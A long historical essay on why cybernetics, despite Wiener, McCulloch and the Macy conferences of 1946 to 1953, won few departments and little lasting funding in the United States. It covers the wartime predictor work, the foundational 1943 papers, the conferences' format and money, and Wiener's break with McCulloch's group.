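# Cybernetics and the Macy conferences: why a celebrated science won few departments and little lasting funding

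## What cybernetics was and what an established field needs

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. It took shape in the United States during and just after the Second World War. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system acts, senses the result, and uses it to adjust what it does next. A thermostat works this way, and cyberneticians held that a hand reaching for a glass does too. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues coined the name in the summer of 1947 from the Greek word for a steersman. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, applied it to all of "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal".

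The people who developed cybernetics came from very different fields. Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist at the University of Illinois, treated the brain as a logical machine and chaired the ten conferences on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded between 1946 and 1953. John von Neumann, a mathematician at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, brought in digital computing and game theory. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, then married to each other, pressed for applying cybernetics to social problems. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine called the homeostat that restored its own balance, and Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, later ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois. Despite their talent, cybernetics never won departments or renewable funding in the United States, and many of its ideas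 now go by other names.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He took up the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell needed up to twenty seconds to reach an aircraft's height, and in that time the aircraft could fly two miles, according to Malapi-Nelson's doctoral thesis on the rise and fall of cybernetics, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). The gunner had to aim ahead of the aircraft, and a calculating machine called the predictor had to work out where.

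The simplest prediction extends the aircraft's past course in a straight line. Pilots under fire zigzag, but Wiener reasoned that they cannot do so freely. Too sharp a turn will make the pilot black out and may break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a man under strain tends to fly as he was trained to. The past path therefore gives statistical clues to the future one. Wiener and Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer who also flew, looked for the prediction rule that would minimize the average squared error, given the statistics of such paths. In their earlier designs, the better the apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more readily a slight roughness set it swinging, and the longer the swings took to die away.

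To get data, Bigelow built a simulator in which a volunteer used a sluggish joystick to keep a red spot of light on a white one that ran round the walls of a room and jumped at the corners. Each volunteer behaved consistently, but Wiener found no pattern common to them all. A visiting expert, George Stibitz, thought the predictor's performance one second ahead "positively uncanny". It did less well on recorded flights. Malapi-Nelson reports that it barely beat a simpler rival from Bell Laboratories on one flight and did slightly worse on another. Wiener and Bigelow would have needed hundreds more recordings, the United States was by then at war, and they did not recommend building their machine.

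Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the anti-aircraft project was not a success. Wiener was gentler. He said that anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, but that the mathematics proved sound and the government used it for smoothing data. The work also gave him an idea that mattered more for cybernetics. He had to describe the gunner and the pilot as parts of the system, and he knew far more about machines than about men, so he described the men as servomechanisms, machines that use their own error to steer themselves.

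### Correction and overcorrection

Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. The machine compares where it is with where it should be and moves to reduce the difference. Governors on steam engines had worked this way since James Watt, and Wiener and Bigelow proposed that voluntary movement does too. A person who picks up a pencil wills the result, not the contraction of each muscle, and hardly anyone could name the muscles. The nervous system keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up.

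Feedback can also wreck the thing it controls. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees to the left of its target, and at each step the mechanism corrects a fraction *k* of the error it has just measured. The error left over is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With minus signs for errors to the right, the first three steps go like this:

| Fraction corrected, *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
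| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 2.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.28 |

At 0.5 the gun approaches its target gradually. At 1.5 it overshoots every time but still settles. Past 2 each correction leaves a larger error than the one before, so the gun swings ever wider. Real machines move continuously and respond late, which makes the mathematics harder, but excessive feedback can still make them unstable. Wiener showed that some simple mechanisms tolerate feedback of any strength, while one with a fixed delay goes into growing oscillation once the feedback passes a definite limit.

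Engineers called such swings hunting. Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether the same fault could occur in a body. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and an old friend of Wiener's, whether there was an illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and begins to swing uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient looks healthy while he sits still, but when he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then back past it the other way, until it only oscillates.

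Wiener compared the man with the tremor to a patient with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that destroys the nerve pathways carrying information about the position of the legs. The second patient's muscles are sound, but he has to watch his feet as he walks, and he falls if blindfolded. In terms of the gun, he can no longer measure the error, while the man with the tremor can measure it but gets the size of the correction wrong.

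Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation", which is strong language for one resemblance in outward behaviour. He and Rosenblueth then ran a harder test. In Mexico in 1946 they loaded a muscle in a cat's thigh until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, and calculated the rhythm with the methods engineers used to analyse hunting, or oscillation, in machines. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, but with so wide a spread it seems only encouraging. The two men did not publish until they had repeated the work.

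### Two papers of 1943

The argument about purpose had by then been in print for three years. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose acceptable to science again. Explaining a thing by its goal had been in disrepute since the scientific revolution, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. They avoided this problem by locating the goal in the present workings of the system. In their restricted sense, behaviour is teleological, or goal-directed, when the difference between the system's present state and its final state controls what it does.

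"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose more narrowly than common speech does. A clock is useful, but it isn't purposeful in this sense because its movement isn't directed toward a final state. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but without feedback, because the snake aims beforehand and strikes too quickly to adjust to the frog's movement. The paper also ranks predictions by order. A cat that runs to where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how high an order of prediction they can make.

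The article also makes the comparison with the tremor, but it replaces the gun with a machine that chases a moving light, presumably because the gun work was secret. From this comparison, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They claimed that the same analysis of behaviour would work for machines and organisms, though they granted that the two differ deeply in what they are made of and how they use energy. How far a science could rely on such a likeness was soon disputed. Mead later called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics", as quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

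The other founding paper of that year, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), applied logic to the nervous system. McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician, saw that a nerve cell, which either fires or does not, behaves like a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at nearly the same moment, that any active inhibitory connection prevents it from firing, that the only significant delay occurs at the junction between cells, and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, they proved that logical formulas can describe the behaviour of any net without loops, and that for any formula meeting certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the formula prescribes.

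McCulloch and Pitts used a heat illusion as their example. A cold object that touches the skin briefly feels hot, while one that stays feels only cold. In their model, time runs in steps, one for each junction a signal crosses. The cell for "cold" should fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. The cell for "heat" should fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and had gone quiet by two steps ago. They then built the net from these two sentences, connection by connection. They did not believe real nerves were this simple, since learning, for example, alters them, and they said that they did not regard the formal equivalence as a factual explanation.

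Nets with loops were harder to analyse, because a signal can go round a loop indefinitely and leave a trace of a past event without any record of when it happened. Loops also connected the two papers, since one described behaviour that runs in a circle, out through the muscles and back through the senses, and the other gave a precise account of the tissue that forms part of that circle. The new electronic computers were related to both. When Pitts came to work with Wiener in the autumn of 1943, Wiener showed him vacuum tubes, which switch on and off much as the idealized nerve cells do. That winter Wiener and von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton, where they agreed that they had much in common and should work towards a shared vocabulary.

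Wiener's 1948 book brought these ideas together and added two large subjects, information and homeostasis. Wiener measured information in choices between equally likely alternatives. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had reached much the same measure while working on how to code messages. Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps its vital quantities within limits. A person can hardly survive a lasting change of five degrees Celsius in body temperature, and Wiener concluded that the body must contain a set of thermostats and governors adequate for a large chemical plant.

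### What makes a field last

In this report, a field counts as established when it has five things: paid posts, students, renewable money, shared standards of good work, and a name that its members keep using. Posts let people make a living from the subject, and students replace them when they retire. Money has to be renewable because a field can't continue on a grant that ends with one project or one patron's interest. Shared standards let members tell strong work from weak and defend the difference to outsiders. The name matters because universities create chairs under names, and work published under another field's name earns credit for that field.

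Wiener and Rosenblueth had felt most of these needs. They had dreamed for years of an institute where independent scientists could work together in the gaps between disciplines. They chose a new name because every existing term was too biased towards one side of the subject. They and the Rockefeller Foundation arranged a five-year plan for each to spend six months at the other's institution in alternate years. Wiener listed a training scheme for newcomers among the plan's aims and called it a very difficult problem.

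Cybernetics had a weak start by the five marks of an established field. The plan had a fixed term and depended on two men whose salaries came from older disciplines. The training scheme did not yet exist, and the closest thing to it at MIT, a course on the new methods of filter design, belonged to electrical engineering. Standards were firm only in prediction, where the better predictor was the one with the smaller average squared error. Wiener doubted that the study of societies could have a similar standard, because the runs of comparable statistics were too short. The name was the strongest of the five marks.

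Writers disagree about whether cybernetics later failed. Malapi-Nelson writes of a "collapse" that set in about a decade after the field's wartime beginnings. He notes that people usually blame a lack of funding, but he blames tensions inside the theory. Pickering describes a field that flourished into the 1960s and has kept changing form since. In a new preface of 1961, Wiener called cybernetics "an existing science" and worried that his book would now seem trite because engineers had become so familiar with its ideas. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, since ideas can become commonplace while the people who work on them still have no department. The answer also depends on the country. Soviet authorities at first distrusted cybernetics but came to accept it from the mid-1950s on, and China gained its first cybernetics laboratory in 1962. The lack of departments is most puzzling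 in the United States, where the subject began.

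## The Macy conferences, 1946 to 1953

In its first years, American cybernetics had a regular meeting but no building. The ten Macy conferences, nine at the Beekman Hotel in New York and one in Princeton, brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for them. Kate Macy Ladd, an heiress who spent much of her life as an invalid, set up the foundation in 1930 with a first gift of $5 million and named it after her father. She wanted it to focus more on "the architecture of ideas" than on putting up buildings or fitting out laboratories. This made it a very suitable patron for a new subject that belonged to no department, at least while the work required only conversation.

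### Fremont-Smith's format

At the foundation's first conferences, as was usual, researchers read papers and chosen speakers replied with prepared comments. Frank Fremont-Smith, a neuropathologist from Harvard Medical School who became the foundation's medical director in 1936, replaced the papers with informal discussion, according to Tudico's *The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation* (2012). He cared more about clarifying a problem than solving it. He also believed in interruption, and published a neurological justification of it in 1969. Between 1941 and 1960 the foundation held about 160 conferences under his direction, on subjects such as blood clotting, liver injury and ageing.

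The Macy conferences on cybernetics grew out of a May 1942 meeting on hypnosis and the conditioned reflex. There Rosenblueth described the work on purposeful behavior that he, Wiener and Bigelow would publish the next year. Mead later claimed that she was too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *History of Cybernetics*. McCulloch immediately began pressing Fremont-Smith for a follow-up meeting, and Bateson did the same once the war ended. Fremont-Smith had planned to invite biologists, physiologists and mathematicians, but he added social scientists at Bateson's urging.

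The group met in March 1946, then every autumn and spring until 1948, and once a year after that. Meetings normally lasted two full days. About twenty core members had a standing invitation, and the group replaced some of those who left. Fremont-Smith had planned for at most five guests at a time but dropped that limit at the third meeting. More than forty guests came in all, most only once. Speakers gave talks, but anyone could interrupt, and many debates did not begin with a talk. Fremont-Smith told the first meeting that every such group was an experiment and that he would plan more meetings if this one excited the members enough, so continued funding depended on their enthusiasm.

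### McCulloch in the chair

In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch told the members how he had run their discussions. He watched their faces, guessed which side each would take, and gave the floor to "the malcontent", because he had found this kept everybody alert. Guests sometimes misunderstood and quarrelled, while those who agreed kept quiet, so the printed transcripts give readers plenty of objection and hardly any agreement.

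Whitaker (2003) wrote *The Macy Conferences* to correct several legends about who attended, after compiling a history of the field for the American Society for Cybernetics. Ashby came once, as a guest, and Shannon three times. Wiener and von Neumann missed the last three meetings. Most participants worked on the nervous system or in psychology, and the fiercest arguments were between them and the mathematicians and engineers. The core group had no economist or political scientist, although Wiener and von Neumann had told the first meeting that their theories would be useful to both. Whitaker adds that the core group never gained a physical scientist, but this overlooks von Foerster.

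The interests of the chairman, McCulloch, strongly influenced what the conferences discussed. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions by subject, and the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings gives his count. Of roughly 54 discussions, 17 concerned McCulloch's question of whether one logical machine could model both brain and computer. Eleven dealt with human communication and only four with information theory.

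Members tended to propose guests they knew or agreed with, and this sometimes went badly. The worst quarrel was over Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, the school that studies how people perceive whole patterns. In October 1946 the group could not agree on what the school's terms meant, and put the matter off until Köhler could explain them. Bateson and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop privately told McCulloch they doubted this was wise. When Köhler spoke a year later, McCulloch and Pitts told him his theory had no evidence behind it. His colleague Molly Harrower threatened to resign. The others talked her out of it, but she left for good before the sixth meeting. Max Delbrück, a biophysicist whom von Neumann wanted in the core group, came once, in 1948. He later told the historian Steve Heims that the meeting was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

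The group published no proceedings of these early meetings. Attempts to record them mostly failed, Mead took notes in a shorthand nobody else has deciphered, and McCulloch circulated summaries only from the third meeting on. His papers include a set of files, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meetings, I-X*, which also covers the unpublished meetings. Publication began with the sixth meeting, in March 1949, when von Foerster came as a guest and gave a paper on memory. The members made him editor of their transactions, supposedly so that he could practise his English, with Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber to help him.

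Von Foerster found the conference's title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", unwieldy and suggested using Wiener's word, cybernetics, instead. The others agreed enthusiastically, and von Foerster remembered Wiener leaving the room to hide his tears. By then the group had met for three years, under three different titles, without a single name for its subject.

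### Two days in March 1950

Ralph Gerard, a neurophysiologist, opened the seventh conference by repeating a view he had raised at the first, that the brain was more analogue than digital. An analogue device such as a slide rule represents numbers by lengths that vary continuously, while a digital one such as an abacus uses beads that count only in set positions. McCulloch and Pitts had built their model from cells that either fire or do not, so if Gerard was right, their logic described at most part of what the brain does.

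The debate was lively, and many of those present found it frustrating. Bateson asked the group to settle what the two words meant, and reminded them that they had already had this argument over Köhler. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver, who had asked the first meeting how a brain recognizes a shape, thought Köhler's theory and McCulloch's were both too abstract to help explain vision. Gerard also complained about publicity, because magazines such as *Time* were presenting the group as the vanguard of a fusion of man and machine. He said members had begun by offering ideas freely and had since grown overconfident, and he warned them against mathematical models that no experiment could check.

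By comparison, the discussion of J. C. R. Licklider's talk was almost relaxed. Licklider, who later helped bring about the computer network ARPANET, had measured how far speech can be distorted before listeners stop understanding it. He brought graphs of frequency and of clipping, in which a circuit cuts off the peaks of the sound wave. Mead asked whether this was translation, and other members told stories from their travels. Mead then argued that translation depends on how people group languages. Someone who groups all the European languages together regards another of them as just one more to learn, but thinks of Hawaiian or Japanese as quite different. The members also discussed tone of voice and the speech of parrots. The discussion finally returned to engineering with Shannon's paper on the redundancy of printed English.

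Licklider can't have got much help with his acoustics, but Mead had a point. A listener who makes sense of a mangled sentence draws on what she already knows of the language, and Shannon measured something closely related when he worked out how predictable written English is. Both ideas came up at the same meeting, which would have been unlikely anywhere else in 1950, but nobody was responsible for connecting them.

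When McCulloch summed up three years later, he included Licklider's finding that speech stays intelligible even when half of every tenth of a second is noise much louder than the voice, but he left out the question about translation. On Gerard's subject, he supplied the definitions Bateson had asked for, then presented it as the group's view that nerve cells could carry so much information only by acting in discrete steps. Gerard probably had not come to agree with this. McCulloch admitted that a reader might find the consensus more often in his statement than in the transactions.

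### What the foundation paid for

The Macy Foundation paid for the meetings and for printing the discussions. Tudico gives no separate figure for the cybernetics series, but the foundation's total spending was modest, at about $5.6 million on all grants, conferences and publications between 1930 and 1955. In his account of these years, he mentions conferences and monographs on cybernetics but no chair, fellowship or laboratory.

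The experiments therefore depended on funding from other sources. McCulloch worked in his laboratory in Chicago, and Wiener, Pitts and Rosenblueth worked at the Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City. Members tried to test new ideas after a meeting, but McCulloch recalled that six months was seldom long enough to collect the data. The foundation did support medical research, so a physiologist in the group could presumably have applied to it for help with an experiment, but his application would have been for work in physiology rather than cybernetics.

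A few years later the same foundation showed that it could build up a field. Between 1955 and 1965 it set aside $5 million to draw talented people into academic careers in obstetrics and human reproduction, nearly as much as it had spent on everything in its first twenty-five years. In 1963 it endowed chairs in obstetrics at Columbia and Harvard with $500,000 each. Ladd's preference for ideas over buildings did not rule out endowed chairs. Her wish that the money go first to health and medicine mattered more, because a medical charity had an obvious reason to pay for professors of obstetrics and hardly any to pay for professors of control and communication.

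Cybernetics also depended more on the conference format than most of Fremont-Smith's subjects did. A specialist who attended a meeting on blood clotting could go home to colleagues and students who worked on blood, but cybernetics in the United States had little beyond the conference itself.

### The last meeting and McCulloch's summary

By 1952 the group was breaking up. Wiener had left, for reasons that had little to do with the foundation, and so had von Neumann. McCulloch opened the ninth conference by complaining that clashing schedules kept regular members away, and that secrecy prevented von Neumann and the psychologist Alex Bavelas from discussing their current work. That conference had more guests than any other in the series, among them Ashby, whose homeostat Bigelow attacked. The foundation moved the tenth conference to Princeton, supposedly for von Neumann's convenience, although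 he had stopped attending.

The tenth meeting, in April 1953, was lively but vague. McCulloch reported on his and Pitts's theory of how nerve nets recognize shapes and musical chords, went through the strong arguments against it, and conceded with good humour. Teuber thought the discussions so empty that he threatened to resign as an editor if they were published. The others gave way, and the last volume, published in 1955, contains papers but omits the debates, which were the purpose of the format.

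Fatigue seems to explain the end of the cybernetics meetings better than any withdrawal of money. The foundation kept holding conferences, and in 1954 it began a series on group processes in which Bateson and Bavelas took part. Tudico dates the foundation's shift from medical research to medical education to the middle and late 1950s, too late to have stopped the cybernetics meetings. The shift helps explain why the foundation did not return to cybernetics, since it ended all research grants in 1963.

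McCulloch wrote a summary of the previous nine meetings for this last one. He began with an apology. The participants, he wrote, had never agreed unanimously except on pure theory and on facts that only one of them had been in a position to observe. Their most notable agreement was that they had got to know one another a little better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". According to Shapiro's *Claus Pias on First-Order Cybernetics*, the historian Claus Pias, who edited the complete transactions, also stresses that the participants did not think they had reached a coherent view.

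People who quote the line about shirt sleeves tend to leave out the roughly ten pages of findings that follow, which is unfair to McCulloch. The main finding was that the important quantity in feedback is information, not energy. A thermostat's signal to a furnace can be tiny, so long as it correctly indicates whether the room is still too cold. McCulloch also reported that feedback loops that are stable on their own can become unstable when connected, and that engineers can stabilize the whole system by adding up part of each returning signal and subtracting the total from one or more of the loops. Physiologists had found such an arrangement in the nervous system.

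Other findings rested on less. Two members had estimated how much a human memory holds. John Stroud, a psychologist, assumed that the brain stores ten snapshots a second, at perhaps a thousand bits each. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so his figure comes to

10 × 1,000 × 2.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bits.

Von Foerster instead based his estimate of memory capacity on how fast people can retrieve memories and how quickly the traces fade. McCulloch put the capacity between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits and called this rough agreement, though the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom and the figure of a thousand bits was only an example.

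McCulloch had shown that six nerve cells, arranged in three feedback chains, are enough to produce an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. The members wondered whether the pecking order of chickens is ever circular in this way, but nobody had adequate data. By then, he recalled, they were so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of that conference. He closed by hoping they would soon agree to use the term "quantity of information" very sparingly.

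Whitaker concludes that the meetings spread cybernetics more than they created it, because Rosenblueth had already presented the central ideas in 1942. This seems mostly right, but it gives too little weight to the shift from energy to information, which McCulloch said happened while the group was meeting. McCulloch credited even that shift to Wiener and his friends, who had done much of the work elsewhere.

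### A field without students

One argument against funding only conferences is that a meeting that invites people for their distinction recruits nobody at the start of a career. When the Macy members went home, they taught physiology or psychology, because their universities paid them to, and their students looked for jobs in those fields. Whitaker writes that attendees arrived and departed as mathematicians and psychologists, and that no one claimed to have become a "cybernetician". On this view, the foundation paid for seven years of attention from people who had other jobs and didn't depend on cybernetics for a living, so they could drop it when their attention wandered.

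Von Foerster is the best counterexample. He came to the sixth conference as a stranger with poor English and left it as the editor of the group's transactions. Nine years later he opened his own laboratory at Illinois. The meetings made his career in cybernetics by giving him a reputation and friends, but he had already trained as a physicist, and he still needed a university before he could have students.

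Bavelas's work also changed after he joined in 1948 as a follower of Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist close to the Gestalt school. By 1951 he was presenting much more exact experiments on how small groups pass messages. The conferences also influenced some people who never joined. In September 1946 Bateson organized a separate meeting where the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton heard about the new ideas, and both later drew on systems thinking in their theories. Heims, in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), therefore treats the members as founders of postwar American social science. If he is right, the conferences had many intellectual heirs, but they were sociologists and psychologists.

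The published transactions carried the discussions to a wider audience. J. O. Wisdom (1955) reviewed the eighth volume in the *International Journal of Psychoanalysis*, so they had readers well outside engineering. It is harder to tell how many, and the American Society for Cybernetics now describes the volumes as relatively rare. They seem to have kept some appeal, since *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) reports on a recent effort to revive the meetings. A student in 1952 could learn the vocabulary of cybernetics from these books but could not take a degree in it or easily find a supervisor.

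The counter-evidence shows that conferences can spread ideas and occasionally make a career, but not that they produced students. It is less clear that the foundation was to blame for the lack of students. Several members held university posts and could have tried to train cyberneticians. Whitaker finds little sign that the members were trying to found a discipline, and thinks most of them attended to learn what the new ideas could do for their own research. Fellowships might have changed that by training younger people with no loyalty to an older field, or the fellows might have remained physiologists and only read more widely.

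Mead, who had attended the Macy meetings, raised the problem of successors when cyberneticians later formed a formal society. In "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" (1968; passage reprinted by the American Society for Cybernetics, 2010), she asked how the new society could avoid growing steadily older until young people no longer wanted to join because they could not communicate with its members. She proposed treating the society as a system with its own requirements and working out how many members it needed and from which groups. She was not sure that it had to last. "Or should we plan for the society to die in ten years?" she asked, noting that the founders could set an end date at the start and extend it later. Fremont-Smith's group had set no end date and continued from one meeting to the next for as long as enough people wanted to come.

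## Norbert Wiener refuses military money and breaks with McCulloch

In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch attributed Wiener's absences from the Macy conferences to a lack of time, but by 1952 Wiener was also refusing to speak to him. Wiener had given up military work several years earlier. Writers have suggested both decisions as causes of the decline of cybernetics in the United States. MIT, where Wiener taught and where McCulloch's group moved in 1951, was the most likely place for a permanent centre.

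### The letter of January 1947

A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, which organized American weapons research. Wiener refused and told the man he was also bringing his reply to the attention of other scientists. *The Atlantic Monthly* published the reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

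Wiener respected the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that an answer could help to kill people, and he thought a scientist in that position had to set limits. He would set them himself rather than let the government do it. "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate," he wrote. During the war the government had kept even people on the same project from talking freely, and he expected that the same policy in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science.

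Wiener thought the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody in the United States. He was wrong about that, since guided missiles later took over much of the work of the anti-aircraft guns he had tried to improve. His argument was stronger against long-range missiles, which he saw as a supplement to the atomic bomb.

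The refusal was mostly symbolic. Wiener told the researcher that he could ask the government for the paper, and admitted that anyone determined enough would get it. But he welcomed the chance to raise the moral issue, and said he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". A year later, in a passage of *Cybernetics* that Malapi-Nelson quotes, he argued that suppressing the new ideas would only leave them to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He seems to have wanted to stay out of weapons work and make other scientists think about it, without expecting to stop the missiles.

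### Who paid for Wiener's work

The letter was about information, but Wiener soon applied the same principle to money. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *Norbert Wiener*, a 2005 essay in The New York Review of Books, that Wiener decided after the atomic bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry. Wiener also worried about what their patronage did to scientists. In a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana, reported in Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he said the war had drawn in many young men before they were in a position to work freely on their own.

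MIT continued to employ Wiener, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported his research with Rosenblueth. The foundation's *Annual Report 1947* (1947) lists a $27,500 grant to the two men for exchange visits and joint work on the mathematics of the nervous system. The foundation's medical and natural sciences divisions shared the cost. If the grant covered the whole five-year plan, it came to $5,500 a year. In the same year the foundation gave $190,000 over five years to a Florida laboratory that bred chimpanzees for research, and a total of $300,000 to MIT and the California Institute of Technology for work that joined biology to physics and chemistry.

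The grant was enough for two men to travel and run experiments, but it could not have paid for an institute. The foundation listed the work as mathematical biology rather than cybernetics. The money came from a larger programme to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an organization for donors, that programme ended in 1951, when industry and public research were already pursuing the same methods. Wiener and Rosenblueth worked together for nearly ten years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rosenblueth, Arturo*, and published on how impulses travel through networks of nerve cells and on the statistics of how they pass from one cell to the next.

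### McCulloch's group at MIT

Pitts had joined Wiener at MIT in 1943, left to work for a company on the atomic bomb project for two years, then returned. In 1951, at Pitts's urging, Wiener and Jerome Wiesner of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics invited three of Pitts's friends to join the laboratory: McCulloch, the physiologist Pat Wall, and Jerome Lettvin, a neurologist who had studied under McCulloch. Lettvin recalled in *Warren and Walter* that Wiesner wanted a centre to create the new science of brain and mind, which they all felt was about to appear.

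McCulloch gave up a full professorship of psychiatry at Illinois to come to MIT, and Wall gave up an associate professorship at the University of Chicago. MIT hired them as research associates. Lettvin said he gave up nothing, because he had spent almost four years at a state hospital and was becoming as institutionalized as the patients. McCulloch had come to learn more advanced mathematics from Wiener and to have Wiener criticize his ideas.

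The laboratory had grown out of MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory. Malapi-Nelson describes it as having more than enough money and says its research on human cognition was part of a larger programme of military research. Wiener was refusing military money himself while helping his friends into a laboratory that depended on it. His actions were more consistent than they appear, because he had written in 1947 that other scientists should make their own decisions.

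### Why Wiener broke with them

Within months he cut them off. Lettvin dates the break to 1952, but Wilson's *Would I Had Him with Me Always* (2009) and most other accounts put it in 1951. Lettvin may have misremembered, since he also wrongly recalled that the Macy group met for a week each year at an inn in Princeton.

Pitts and Lettvin, delighted with their new laboratory, had sent Wiener and Rosenblueth a joke letter addressing them as noble and "puissant lords". Wiener telegraphed a colleague of theirs that the letter was impertinent and that he was permanently ending all connection with their projects. He gave McCulloch no explanation. The group at first expected the quarrel to pass, because Wiener had been through such crises before. James Killian, MIT's president, kept a folder of the resignation letters Wiener had sent him over the years.

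The telegram is the best evidence from the time, and by itself it suggests that the joke had offended Wiener. But a joke seems too small a reason for a silence that lasted until he died. His state of mind may explain part of his silence. He had been writing a memoir of his unhappy childhood, and publishers, including MIT's press, kept rejecting it. A friend remembered him weeping in a restaurant as he talked about his past.

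Wilson reports that some people blamed the break on an intellectual disagreement. Wiener preferred statistics and continuous quantities, while McCulloch preferred logic. But Wiener had just helped bring McCulloch to MIT, so such a disagreement would have had to become bitter very quickly.

Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman gave another explanation in *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, their 2005 biography of Wiener. In their account, Wiener's wife, Margaret, detested McCulloch and his liberal way of life, and wanted to separate the two men. At a dinner in Mexico she told Wiener that McCulloch's young colleagues had seduced the Wieners' daughter Barbara while she stayed at McCulloch's house in Chicago. The accusation was false, but Wiener believed it without checking. The joke letter reached him the next day.

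Conway and Siegelman had this story from Lettvin, who had heard it about ten years after the dinner from Rosenblueth, who was there. Both daughters also described other false accusations of sexual misconduct that their mother, Margaret, had made against them. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson found the case convincing on the whole but still had doubts. He noted that the story rested on Rosenblueth's word alone and that Rosenblueth might have had reasons to invent it. Margaret had died in 1989 and could not answer. The daughters' memories make it easier to believe that she would say such a thing, but they are not evidence that she said it that evening.

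Lettvin wrote in a 1989 essay that the Wiener family had turned a personal misunderstanding into a violent rift, and he declined to say more. He was probably relying on Rosenblueth's version, which he had known for more than twenty years by then, rather than providing independent support for it. The story is still the best explanation available, because it accounts for how sudden and complete the break was. Later writers have tended to leave out the doubts. Aaronson, in *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic*, recommends a magazine article about Pitts and states as fact that Wiener's wife lied.

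### Pitts after the break

Pitts was writing a doctoral thesis under Wiener on nets of nerve cells connected in three dimensions. In their 1943 paper he and McCulloch had dealt with nets in which they could specify every connection, but Pitts now wanted to describe large nets with random connections. According to Lettvin, he showed that under very loose conditions a pattern of activity at one edge of such a net corresponds to a pattern at another edge, though not in a simple way. If the input stops changing, the statistics of the output eventually stop changing too.

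In 1951 he proposed an experiment to go with the theory. The experimenters would cut a slab of an animal's cortex off from the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply intact. They would stimulate one edge through many electrodes and record at the opposite edge. Comparing the strength of each frequency going in and coming out would give a measure of how the cells in the slab were connected. Lettvin thought the experiment technically difficult and "a computational nightmare".

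After the break, Pitts destroyed his thesis. McCulloch later arranged for him to receive a doctorate for his published work, but Pitts refused to sign the papers. By the late 1950s he was having seizures from heavy drinking. He died in May 1969, aged 46, alone in a boarding house.

Pitts declined gradually and kept working for some years. He designed an experiment to locate where electric current entered and left the tissue inside a cat's spinal cord. The group spent almost a year doing the calculations by hand and published the results in 1955. Pitts then studied smell with a younger colleague, Bob Gesteland, who continued for another eight years after Pitts lost interest.

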